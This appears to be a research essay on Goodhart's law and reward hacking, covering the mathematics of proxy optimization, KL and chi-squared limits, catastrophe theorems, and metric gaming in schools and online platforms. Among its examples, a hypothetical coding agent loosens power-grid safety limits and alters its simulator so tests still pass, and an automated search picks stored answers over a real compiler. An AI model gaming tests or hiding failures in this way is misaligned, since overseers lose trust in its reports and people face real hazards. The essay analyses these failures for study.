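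A proxy that starts out useful stays useful even if ability and luck are correlated, as long as the two are jointly normal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives them a covariance c, which changes the share to (Var(X) + c)/(Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2c). The share rises to 0.94 if weaker candidates tend to be luckier (c = −20) and falls to 0.73 if stronger candidates do (c = 20). It is negative only if the score was negatively correlated with ability from the start.

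Now keep ability normal but let luck have any distribution, still independent of ability. If the company hires everyone who scores above a cut-off m, the average ability of the people it hires, relative to the average candidate, is

Var(X) · h(m),

where h(m) is the rate at which raising the cut-off excludes the remaining candidates, as a share of them per point. (This follows from Stein's identity for the normal distribution.) The tail of the score distribution therefore determines what happens to the target:

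- With normal luck, h keeps rising. It is 0.23 at a cut-off of 25 and 0.42 at 50, so average ability rises from 23 to 42.
- With an exponential tail, h settles at a constant. If that constant is 0.1, average ability levels off at 10.
- With heavy-tailed error, h falls. If the chance of luck above x shrinks like 1/x³, h is about 3/m far out, so average ability is about 3 at a cut-off of 100 and 1.5 at 200.

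El-Mhamdi and Hoang find both a plateau and a decline for a target spread evenly between 0 and 1. They call the plateau a weak form of Goodhart's law and the decline a strong form. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for cases in which the target falls to its lowest possible value, so they would call the same decline weak.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when the target is bounded and the error follows a power law, selecting a fraction smaller than roughly √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and target. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half, and with 0.99 it is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits are much too strict for some other distributions. In an example where the target also had a power-law tail, selection became harmful only at about one candidate in four million. When the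 target's tail is heavier than the error's, the proxy gets more reliable as selection gets stricter.

If the error in candidates' scores is independent of their ability, a stronger candidate is always at least as likely as a weaker one to clear the cut-off, so the people the company hires can't be worse on average than people picked at random. Heavy-tailed error can eliminate the whole benefit of selection, but the average can fall below that of random hiring only if the error depends on ability.

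### Why a limit on KL divergence can fail

Majka and El-Mhamdi report that Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that limiting a model's KL divergence can fail to prevent reward hacking when the reward is heavy-tailed. In that case, some policy always has an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a small KL penalty and a low true reward.

When large errors in the proxy are likely enough, a small change to the model can raise the proxy score greatly without improving the answers. Suppose the chance that an answer's proxy score exceeds its true quality by more than x is 1/x³. A model behaves as before 99.9% of the time, and otherwise gives an answer whose error exceeds a million. Such answers originally had a chance of 10⁻¹⁸, so the KL divergence is about 0.001 · log(0.001/10⁻¹⁸), or 0.03 nats, far less than the 1.4 nats for choosing the best of ten answers. The average proxy score rises by at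 least 1,000, while the average quality of the answers hardly changes. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same shift would require a KL divergence of about 500 million nats.

This shows that bad policies exist within the limit, but not that training finds them. An answer with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ will not appear in any realistic sample, so the optimizer would have to reach it another way, such as through a series of smaller exploits that each score higher than the last.

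One proposed remedy is to limit the chi-squared divergence instead, which is the average squared relative change in each answer's probability. Khalaf and colleagues list it among the remedies for reward hacking and cite Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025). In the example, this divergence would be about 10¹², so even a loose limit would rule the policy out. More generally, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

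change in target ≥ change in proxy − s√χ²,

where s is the standard deviation of the error under the starting model. With s = 5 and a limit of 0.25, the error can add at most 2.5 points to the average score, so a larger rise in the proxy must include some real improvement.

This guarantee holds even if the error depends on the target, provided its variance is finite. But it also rules out unexpectedly good results. Suppose the starting model finds an excellent strategy once in a million attempts. Always using that strategy would produce a KL divergence of only 14 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about a million.

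### When the largest errors favour the worst options

A company close to bankruptcy may have the most reason to invent profits. If so, an investor who picks the companies with the very highest reported profits could end up with some of the worst. Unlike with the lucky job candidates, the error in a company's reported profits depends on its true condition.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this kind of dependence can make the average target fall without limit as selection gets stricter. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the target, but its tail is thicker for worse options. Someone who checked the average error and its spread at every value of the target would miss the problem, because the errors differ only in the extremes.

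In another example, by Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors occur mostly when the target is small, and the target falls towards zero, its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. At a cut-off of 10, the average target is about 1/100 when the tail parameter is 3 and 1/10,000 when it is 5, which gives a lighter tail. But the parameter also controls how strongly large errors are associated with small targets, so the example does not show that lighter tails are more dangerous in general.

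Feedback could produce dependent errors in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to prefer the content it has already shown. Their test gave the user's original taste ten times too much weight. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, test score and true satisfaction correlated at 0.8. The version with the highest test score scored 986 on true satisfaction, while the best version for the user scored 56,539. They present this as an illustration of the risk, not as evidence that real recommenders behave this way.

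### Omitted features and limited options

Even a proxy without measurement error can do harm if it leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study proxies that include only some of the features people care about. According to the summary of their result in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), optimizing such a proxy can be arbitrarily bad in some cases, under certain assumptions. In one such case, limited resources make the omission harmful.

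Suppose an employee has ten hours a week. A phone call takes one hour and a report takes two. The company needs both but counts only calls. The employee makes three calls, writes two reports and has three hours free. Under mild pressure to raise the count, the employee fills the free hours with calls, which does no harm. After that, every two extra calls take the place of a report. If the company needs one report a week to keep its licence, losing the last report does far more damage than losing the first. The decline starts when the spare time runs out, and how bad it gets depends on how much people need the work that isn't counted.

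Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric account of similar failures. Suppose now that only reports have value, but the metric gives 3 points for a report and 2 for a call. On a graph of calls against reports, the possible weeks form a triangle whose corners are an idle week, ten calls and five reports. In reinforcement learning, the axes are how often an agent takes each action in each situation, and the possible behaviours form a polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat faces and corners. Rewards are weighted sums of these frequencies, so some corner always has the highest score.

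An optimizer that follows the steepest increase in the score starts from an idle week and adds two calls for every three reports. The available time is used up at 2.5 calls and 3.75 reports, where the score is 16.25. After that, the optimizer can raise the score only by replacing reports with calls, gaining one point for each report it replaces with two calls. It ends with ten calls, no reports and a score of 20. The target rises from 0 to 3.75 and then falls back to 0, even though the optimizer moves gradually throughout.

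A slight change in the metric can cause a sudden change in the best policy. At 1.4 points per call, five reports score higher than ten calls. At 1.6, ten calls score higher, so the number of reports under the best policy falls from five to none.

Greater capability could cause the same kind of sudden change by adding a corner to the set of options. If the employee learned to automate calls, a week spent only on calls would suddenly score much higher than any week that included reports. Pan and colleagues' agents that stopped on the ramp may have found a similar new option. A target can therefore change gradually as pressure increases on a fixed set of options, and abruptly when a new option appears.

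To find out how common declines are, Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in small artificial environments, mostly grids, trees and random networks of states. They made each proxy by mixing the target with another random reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the target fell as pressure increased. That percentage includes drops of any size and depends on how they generated the proxies, so it is not an estimate of how often real metrics fail.

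They also derive a rule for stopping in time. Designers choose θ, the largest angle they think possible between the directions in which proxy and target increase fastest. They then stop optimising when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour drops below sin θ times its unconstrained maximum. For the employee, θ is 34°, so the threshold is 55% of the maximum. Along the edge, the gain is only 12% of the maximum, so the company would stop at 3.75 reports. Continuing would be safe only if the company knew that the angle was less than about 7°.

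The rule prevented the decline in every experiment, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. It stops as soon as any target within the angle θ could start to fall, even if most would still rise. It may fail if designers underestimate the angle, and they may find it hard to set a reliable upper limit on the angle without knowing the target.

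### Choosing among ready-made answers

When an optimizer only selects from existing answers, the shape follows from the average quality r(u) of answers at each proxy rank u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. With the best of n answers, the average target is

∫₀¹ r(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

As n grows, best-of-n picks more often from the top ranks. Its pick comes from the top 5% of answers 40% of the time when n is 10, and 92% of the time when n is 50. In an experiment by Khalaf and colleagues, the proxy misranked only the top 5%. Once n reached about 50, a rule that favoured high scores without always taking the highest did about 10% better than best-of-n.

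Their four possible curves cover cases where r(u) changes direction at most once, but it can change direction more often. Suppose one job candidate in 1,000 has bought the answers to a test, which adds 60 points to their score regardless of ability. The average ability of the top scorer among n candidates is about 20 for n = 100, 8 for n = 2,000 and 29 for n = 1,000,000. With 2,000 candidates, the top scorer is usually a cheat of ordinary ability. With 1,000,000, about 1,000 candidates have the answers, so the top scorer needs high ability as well. Someone who found the first peak and assumed it was the only one would miss the later rise.

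Khalaf and colleagues find the peak by measuring both proxy and true scores on a sample. This is practical if a slower, more accurate judge is available, but the sample has to include enough of the top ranks.

### Must unlimited capability end in catastrophe?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make the strongest claim about collapse. They consider designers who fix an objective in advance that judges outcomes rather than actions. An agent then learns exactly how its environment works and maximizes that objective. Under certain conditions, the result is catastrophic unless the designers have supplied an enormous amount of information about their preferences.

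In one example, a coding agent runs software for a power grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers could forbid this failure, but there are too many others to list.

The main theorem compares two levels of value. One is what people get from an agent that knows nothing about the environment, which is useless but harmless. The other, close to zero, is what they get when a capable agent optimizes a goal unrelated to their preferences. The safety threshold lies between them. To keep a capable agent above it, the proxy must contain at least

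D/p bits

of information about the true goal. D grows as the value from an unrelated goal gets closer to zero. For a threshold of 0.5 and an unrelated goal worth about 0.001, it is about 4 bits. The other factor, p, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, for whichever outcome is easiest to reach. If p is one in a thousand, the proxy needs 4,000 bits. If p is one in a billion, it needs 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte.

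Half a gigabyte is a lot of human judgement to collect, but not an impossible amount. Marklund and colleagues think far more would be needed, because describing one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and the designers might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes to cover every contingency. Whether catastrophe follows in practice therefore depends heavily on how much data is needed.

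What happens to the target also depends on how far preferences generalize. The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about whether the next one is. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption in a second theorem by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value. The result then depends on the chance of reaching at least one outcome in a group. They argue that this chance may be no higher than for a single outcome, but their argument assumes that all outcomes in a group are equally attainable in any given environment. If a group instead contained a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the chance that at least one is attainable would be 63%, and the factor 1/p would fall from a million to 1.6. Real groups probably lie somewhere between these two cases,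 and where they lie could change the conclusion completely.

Fixing the objective in advance matters just as much. The factor 1/p arises because designers have to rank outcomes before anyone knows which are attainable. If the agent could find out which outcomes were attainable and then ask the designers, they would need to judge only those. In the simplest version of the model, this reduces the requirement from D/p bits to roughly D. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective continually but leave open when this would avert catastrophe. Asking would not help much if the agent could mislead the people who answer.

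Another theorem shows that an agent with limited capability can do better than an uninformed one, however little information its proxy can contain, as long as it can contain some. This takes a suitable proxy and the right level of pressure, and the only other condition is that some uninformed policies turn out better than others. The theorem does not give the size of the benefit or a way to find the right pressure. Together, the results show that a little optimization can help and unlimited optimization can be catastrophic, but the target could decline gradually or drop suddenly between those extremes.

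*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses two reference values to describe how bad a decline is. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is what they would get from a very simple course of events unrelated to their preferences. In the computer game Minecraft, for example, the orthogonal value could be that of a random arrangement of blocks in place of a city that players had built. That is much worse than the city but better than what a malicious agent might build.

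Performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ η · orthogonal value + (1 − η) · baseline value.

In a small grid world, the calculated baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so losing half of the baseline value means falling to 3.9. Under this definition, an agent that has passed its peak but still does better than the baseline does not count as catastrophic. The curves that Gao and colleagues measured therefore show overoptimization well before any loss relative to the starting point.

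One weakness is that V averages over everything the designers are uncertain about. If an agent had a 99% chance of changing nothing and a 1% chance of reducing value to the orthogonal level, its performance would be only 0.01-catastrophic. Someone worried about rare disasters would also need to know the distribution of outcomes.

| Assumption | What happens to the target under stronger optimization | Observable sign |
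|---|---|---|
| Jointly normal target and error, proxy useful at the start | Keeps rising by a fixed share of the proxy's gain | Each rise in the cut-off excludes a growing share of the remaining candidates |
| Normal target, independent error with an exponential tail | Levels off | Each rise excludes a constant share |
| Normal target, independent heavy-tailed error | Rises, then falls back towards its starting level | Each rise excludes a shrinking share, and a few scores are enormous |
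| Largest errors favour the worst options | Can fall far below its starting level | Audits find top scorers worse than randomly chosen ones |
| Proxy omits something that competes for resources | Can fall once spare resources run out | Time or money for unmeasured work starts to shrink |
| Fixed set of policies, proxy weights slightly wrong | Can turn down when the optimizer reaches a limit | The proxy gains less for each change in behaviour |
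| Selection from existing answers | Depends on average quality at each proxy rank | Quality falls among the highest-ranked answers in a sample |
| Fixed outcome-based objective, too little information, unlimited capability | Ends in catastrophe, by an unknown path | Possibly none in advance |

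## How to measure optimization pressure on a society-wide metric

To show that a target collapses under strong optimization, researchers need a way to measure how strong the optimization is. Laboratory researchers have several scales for this, and the same experiment can look gradual on one and abrupt on another. Nobody has settled on a scale for a school system or a video platform, so people can disagree about the shape of the same public record only because they put different things on the horizontal axis.

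### Laboratory scales

In best-of-n sampling, the simplest measure of optimization pressure is n, the number of answers sampled. Another measure is KL divergence, which equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Sampling a thousand times as many answers raises the KL divergence less than sixfold, from 1.40 nats for 10 answers to 8.21 for 10,000.

KL divergence compares two distributions, and its value depends on their order. The usual version averages over the optimized model's answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also gives a bound for the reverse order, n − 1 − log n, which grows almost as fast as n. The table shows these scales for the best-of-n law with a = 1 and b = 0.25.

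| Answers (n) | KL (nats) | √KL | KL, reverse order | Gain in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 6.7 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 94 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 992 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 9,990 | 0.81 |

The gain falls by 0.14 between 1,000 and 10,000 answers. This fall looks gentle on an axis of n, where it covers nine tenths of the plot's width, but six times as steep on an axis of √KL, where it covers about 15%. The rise from 0 to 0.83 looks like a jump on the n axis because it fits into the first thousandth of the width.

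Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula log n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper limit. In their example of a model with two equally likely answers, the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many answers the model writes, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when every possible answer is so unlikely that samples rarely repeat, which is a reasonable assumption for long texts but a poor one for an institution with only a few options. Selection by a cut-off is easier to convert, because taking the top fraction p of candidates produces a divergence of log(1/p). A university that admits the top 1% of applicants applies 4.6 nats, and one that admits the top half applies 0.7.

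Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. In best-of-n, doubling a large n adds only about 0.7 nats. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from an already altered model, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A model can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, for example by coming to prefer "large" to "big", which increases the divergence without changing either score. A tiny but well-aimed change can shift the scores while adding little divergence.

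When Gao and colleagues plotted the target against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap and peaked higher. A public metric's score can rise without more optimization, so it is an unreliable axis even though institutions already publish it. Watch time, for example, also rises when more people buy phones. And if the target collapses while the proxy hardly moves, as happened when Pan and colleagues gave their traffic agents finer control, the plot will show a vertical drop no matter how gradually control changed.

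Karwowski and colleagues define optimization pressure as λ = exp(−α), which runs from 0 to 1. Here α is regularization strength, which sets how much randomness remains in an agent's choices. In one version, the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's value. If one of two actions is better by 0.1, the agent chooses it 52% of the time at λ = 0.37, 73% at 0.90 and almost always at 0.99. The change looks sudden when plotted against λ but gradual when plotted against α on a logarithmic scale, where those three points are evenly spaced.

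Model size and training steps are easy to record but hard to interpret. Over the same number of training steps, the larger of Gao and colleagues' two language models moved less from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, than the smaller one did. Size and KL divergence therefore rank the two runs in opposite orders.

### Stakes, spending and options tried

For an institution, a natural first measure is how much money or how many jobs depend on one more point of the metric, which can be estimated from contracts, bonus rules and advertising prices. If a platform earns 10 cents per hour of viewing and people watch a billion hours a day, a 1% rise in watch time is worth $1 million a day. This measures people's incentive to raise the metric, but not their ability to do so. A teacher with a small bonus and a copy of the answer key may distort the scores more than one with a large bonus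 and no way to cheat. Averages also hide cut-offs, since a bonus for reaching 60% matters much more to a school at 59% than to one at 30%.

Spending on raising the metric is a closer measure of effort. It includes coaching, engineers' wages and computing, which an auditor could find in an institution's accounts. But accounts rarely separate spending on gaming the metric from spending on real improvement, and a lesson on exam questions can do both. Price changes can also alter how much optimization the same budget buys.

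The number of options an institution tries per decision is the closest counterpart to n. Google reports over 700,000 experiments and 4,781 launches for its search engine in 2023, or about 146 experiments per launch. For 2019, it reports around 3,600 launches and more than 17,000 live experiments, which show a change to a small share of real users.

Whether optimization pressure at Google rose or fell between 2016 and 2018 depends on which experiments one counts. Two trade sites give the figures, Search Engine Land for 2016 (in *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year*) and Search Engine Roundtable for 2018. Search quality tests per launch rose from 79 to 184, which would mean the pressure more than doubled, but live experiments per launch fell from 5.9 to 4.7, a drop of about a fifth. Neither number is really n in the best-of-n formula, because Google looks at several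 metrics and can launch many changes instead of only the best one.

Optimization pressure is easier to measure on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two AI models' answers. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), some companies could test several variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best of 27 amounts to 2.3 nats of optimization pressure.

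To see how much luck affects scores, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The difference is within the margin of error, but a company that can discard the lower score still benefits from it. If the reported margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average. An outsider's count of a company's entries omits tests that the company runs internally. It also treats 27 near-copies the same as 27 different models, even though near-copies offer less choice.

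### Distance from a baseline, and audits

Another approach is to ask how far behaviour has moved since before the metric became a target. This needs records from the earlier period. Suppose that before a platform rewarded watch time, 60% of its videos were under five minutes long, 30% were between five and ten, and 10% were longer. Afterwards the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The KL divergence is

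0.3 log(0.3/0.6) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.3) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1) = 0.35 nats.

If the analyst instead sorts the videos only into those under and over five minutes, the divergence is 0.18 nats, about half as much. If creators invent a format after the earlier period, its baseline share is zero and the divergence is infinite. The analyst therefore has to fix the categories in advance and decide how to treat new ones. Video lengths may also change for reasons unrelated to the metric, such as faster internet connections. A comparison with a similar platform that does not reward watch time would help separate those changes from the metric's effect.

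The drift between a metric and an audit measure that earns nobody a reward, such as a confidential survey of viewers, is an estimate of the proxy gap. It therefore belongs on the vertical axis. Using it to measure pressure as well would plot the gap against itself, which gives a straight line by construction. Audits can also share the metric's errors or go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that outside audits of TikTok's recommendations reproduced poorly and that their findings were valid only for a short time.

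### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose measuring how much a firm can change people's behaviour through its algorithm. Let z(u) be what person u does now, and z_f(u) what the same person would do if the firm took action f. For a population U and a set of possible actions F, performative power is

P = sup_{f ∈ F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u ∈ U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

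A firm's performative power is the largest average change in people's behaviour that any of its available actions could cause. Suppose three people watch 30, 60 and 90 minutes a day, and a new ranking would change this to 50, 60 and 70. Average watch time would stay at 60 minutes, but the average change per person would be about 13 minutes. If no other available action would change their viewing more, the firm's performative power is about 13 minutes.

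The effect of any single action gives a lower limit on P, so an investigator doesn't have to try every action. Hardt and colleagues use one such effect from an earlier study of search advertising. Showing an advertisement in the first slot instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per view, a 21% increase over the second slot's average click rate. Treating this as the effect on a whole population assumes that what one person sees doesn't affect what others click.

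Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran an experiment without access to Google's algorithm. More than 80 people used a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, over five months and about 57,000 searches. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, the loss reached 66%. A video feed that plays one recommendation after another may have even more influence, since viewers cannot skip a suggestion without seeing it, but the experiment did not test this.

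Hardt and colleagues also show when a firm would benefit from changing its users' behaviour. A firm can train its algorithm on past behaviour, or run experiments to find which algorithm changes behaviour in its favour. They prove that when performative power is low, running experiments has little advantage over training on past behaviour. In their model of competition, two firms offering perfect substitutes are enough to bring each firm's performative power to zero.

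Performative power is an imperfect measure of pressure because a firm may not use the power it has. *Performative Prediction* (2023) points out that investigators can also apply the definition in retrospect to something a firm did, which is closer to pressure in the sense used here. Hardt and colleagues stress that power is different from harm. A ranking that gets people to bed an hour earlier could show as much power as one that keeps them up an hour later.

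### A measurement plan for watch time

Watch time is a good test case because a platform can record most of these measures at once. YouTube changed its main target from click-through rate to watch time and session length around 2011–2012, according to *Agentic AI* (2026). Earlier records could serve as a baseline for watch time, but they aren't free of optimization, because YouTube was already optimizing for click-through rate.

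| Measure | What to record | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Advertising income per extra hour watched, and bonuses that depend on watch time | Company accounts and contracts |
| Spending | Wages and computing for work on the ranking | Company accounts |
| Options tried | Every ranking change tested per change adopted, with simulations and live tests listed separately | Experiment logs |
| Distance from baseline | Shares of videos by length, topic and format | Archived video data |
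| Audit drift | Change in watch time beside change in viewers' later opinion of that time | Independent survey |
| Performative power | Change in each viewer's minutes when the ranking changes | Randomized experiment |

Historical records alone would fit too many explanations, so the platform should also vary the pressure deliberately. It could randomly assign viewers to rankings that give predicted watch time a weight of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, with the rest on a fixed alternative such as subscriptions. Some days later, independent researchers would ask a sample from each group whether the time had been well spent. The ranking team should not see the individual answers, because it could then start optimizing for them.

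The weight has no meaning outside this platform, but the platform sets it directly, so the pressure doesn't have to be inferred from accounts or logs. If satisfaction drops mainly between 50% and 75%, the next round should test weights in that interval. Three rounds of halving would narrow it to about 3 percentage points. If the drop still fits inside the narrowest interval, that would suggest a phase transition, while a drop that spreads out as the intervals shrink would suggest a steep but smooth curve.

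The platform should then lower the weight again for some of the viewers and continue the survey. If satisfaction stays low, their habits may have crossed a threshold, or the ranking may still rely on earlier data about them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) uses a related design to study a temporary, randomly assigned sleep-reminder campaign on a short-video platform. The design lets the researchers separate later changes in the recommendations from the immediate effect of the reminders.

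The comparison is more reliable when the system chooses some items at random and logs their probabilities. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026) describes a Netflix system that does this for a share of its recommendations, which it reserves for exploration. An analyst can then give an item that had a 1% chance of appearing a weight of 100, and one that had a 50% chance a weight of 2. This corrects for the recommender showing some items far more often than others.

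The plan's main weakness is that creators respond to the platform as a whole. If only a few viewers get a ranking with a low weight on watch time, creators will keep making videos for everyone else. Randomizing viewers therefore measures only how viewers respond to roughly the same supply of videos. To measure creators' response too, the platform would have to vary the weight across countries or languages that share few creators, and there may not be enough of these for a precise result.

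### Cheap search can look like a breaking point

AI can make it much cheaper to generate and test ways of raising a metric. In the invented example below, a platform's spending rises slowly, but the cost of testing each option falls by 99% between years 3 and 4. Satisfaction falls by five points per nat throughout.

| Year | Spending ($ million) | Options per decision | KL (nats) | Satisfaction |
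|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.40 | 93.0 |
| 2 | 11 | 11 | 1.49 | 92.6 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 1.57 | 92.2 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,300 | 6.17 | 69.1 |
| 5 | 14 | 1,400 | 6.24 | 68.8 |

Satisfaction seems to break at $13 million when plotted against spending, but the same five points lie on a straight line if the axis is KL divergence instead. There are no observations between 1.57 and 6.17 nats, though, so an analyst who didn't know how the example was built could not rule out a sudden break in that range.

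Plotting satisfaction against spending can also create the appearance of hysteresis, as if the system had passed a tipping point. If the platform cut its budget back to $10 million in year 6, it could still test 1,000 options per decision, and satisfaction would recover only to about 70, not 93. It would fall short only because $10 million now buys more optimization than it used to.

When two measures of optimization pressure rise together in a fixed relation, as n and KL do here, switching between them changes the steepness of the curve. It does not change whether the target peaks, whether it truly jumps, or whether it recovers along the same path. Spending and the number of options tried have no fixed relation if the price of search changes.

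There is little direct evidence on how AI search affects public metrics. The Arena figures show companies in early 2025 choosing among many variants, not AI systems finding them. *SpecBench* provides closer evidence, because an automated search chose the table of stored answers over the genuine compiler. A count of options would have included the table as just one more attempt, so anyone who uses such counts should also inspect what the search selected.

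Measuring the stakes would not detect an increase in pressure from cheaper search, and total spending could fall while pressure rises. Logs of options tried would show the increase if they include simulations as well as live tests. Distance from a baseline would show large shifts in behaviour, but it could miss a system that changed only the recommendations shown to the 1% of viewers who find it hardest to stop watching. AI could also make audits easier to game, which is a reason to keep their questions secret and change them often.

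Giving a platform more actions to choose from, as AI does, cannot alone reduce its performative power, because P is the largest effect any available action could have. Hardt and colleagues show that, in their model, a firm's power is greatest when it can tailor its decisions to each person. If AI makes this tailoring easier, it should increase the power of platforms that do not already do it, unless better alternatives give their users a reason to leave.

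## What happened when high stakes were attached to public metrics

Researchers who study public metrics rarely know how many options an institution tried or how much its behaviour changed. They usually know when a reward or penalty began, and sometimes who had most to gain from a better number. If they also have an independent measure of the goal, they can check whether the gap was larger where the stakes were higher. But a study with only two levels of pressure can't show whether the gap grew in a straight line, bent or jumped, because all three shapes fit two points.

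### State tests and audit tests

In the 1990s, Kentucky promised teachers money if their schools improved on a new state test, KIRIS. *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reported gains in every subject in elementary, middle and high schools. But teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. According to Education Week (1998), reviewers of the test recommended changes that would have delayed the money by at least two years. Without those changes, the reviewers wrote, they would be "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions".

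Texas allows a more direct check for a gap than teachers' opinions do, because samples of its pupils took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no consequences for anyone, as well as the state test. Pupils had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and the results affected evaluations of teachers and principals and sometimes their pay. Teachers gave the state test to their own pupils, and each year's questions closely resembled the previous year's, which the state had published.

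*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on the state test with gains on NAEP, measured in standard deviations. From 1994 to 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by between 0.31 and 0.49 on the state test, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP, they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. So less than half the reported gain showed up on NAEP, where nobody had a reason to inflate scores, and reading scores had risen by about as much nationwide. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas gained between 0.25 and 0.43 on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, substantially more than the country as a whole, although its gains on the state test were larger still.

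Some evidence suggests that the gap between metric and goal grew with the pressure. Klein and colleagues suggest that the pressure was strongest in the lowest-scoring schools, where many pupils were poor or from minorities and where teachers reported more test preparation. Black and Hispanic pupils gained much more than white pupils on the state test but had no comparable advantage on NAEP. By 1998, the difference between black and white pupils' scores was about half as large on the state test as on NAEP. Some of this could be a ceiling effect, because pupils who already answer nearly everything correctly cannot improve much.

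Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests did well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 between school averages. But school averages on the state mathematics test had a correlation of only 0.02 with those on another mathematics test. Among individual pupils the correlation was 0.46, so stronger pupils still tended to do better on both. This pattern could arise if some schools coached all their pupils more than other schools did. However, the 20 schools were all in one part of Texas and did not represent the state, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from them.

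The main objection to the statewide comparison is that the tests may measure different things. A school could get better at teaching the Texas curriculum without improving as much on a national one. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* also points to an apparent conflict with another team at the same research organization, RAND, which had celebrated Texas's NAEP results. That team compared states with each other after adjusting for differences in pupils' backgrounds, and Texas could do well in such a comparison even if its state test exaggerated its progress. Klein and colleagues compared scores at two dates, so their figures cannot show whether the gap opened in the first year or widened steadily.

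### Cheating in Chicago classrooms

Chicago raised the stakes more for some pupils than for others, which makes it a better test of how the response varies with the stakes. After a change of leadership in 1996, standardized tests mattered much more, particularly for low-achieving pupils. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) searched the answers of pupils in grades three to seven for two signs of cheating by teachers or administrators. One was a large rise in a class's scores followed by an unusually small gain or a decline the next year. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving identical answers to a run of difficult questions. The two signs rarely coincide in honest classrooms, so an excess of classrooms with both indicates cheating.

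Jacob and Levitt used this method to estimate that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5% of classrooms each year. After 1996, cheating rose sharply, but only in low-achieving classrooms. Since all the classrooms were in the same city and took the same tests, the higher stakes are the most likely explanation.

Few studies measure the gap between a public metric and its goal as directly as a 2002 retest in Chicago. The city let researchers retest more than 100 classrooms under controlled conditions, a few weeks after the ordinary test. The classrooms most suspected of cheating had gained 28.8 points in reading over the year, twice the city average of 14.3. On the retest, their scores fell by 16.2 points. Classrooms with large gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains, which were 20.6 points on the first test and 21.1 on the retest.

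The sharp rise after 1996 is harder to interpret, because the method misses most moderate cheating. Jacob and Levitt tested it by altering real answer sheets. They detected the changes only 4% of the time when they corrected three answers for a quarter of a class, but 50 to 60% of the time when they corrected six answers for half the class. The number of altered answers rose fourfold, while the detection rate rose more than twelvefold. So if teachers who already cheated a little gradually cheated more, detected cheating could rise much more sharply than actual cheating.

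### Bunching at the pass mark

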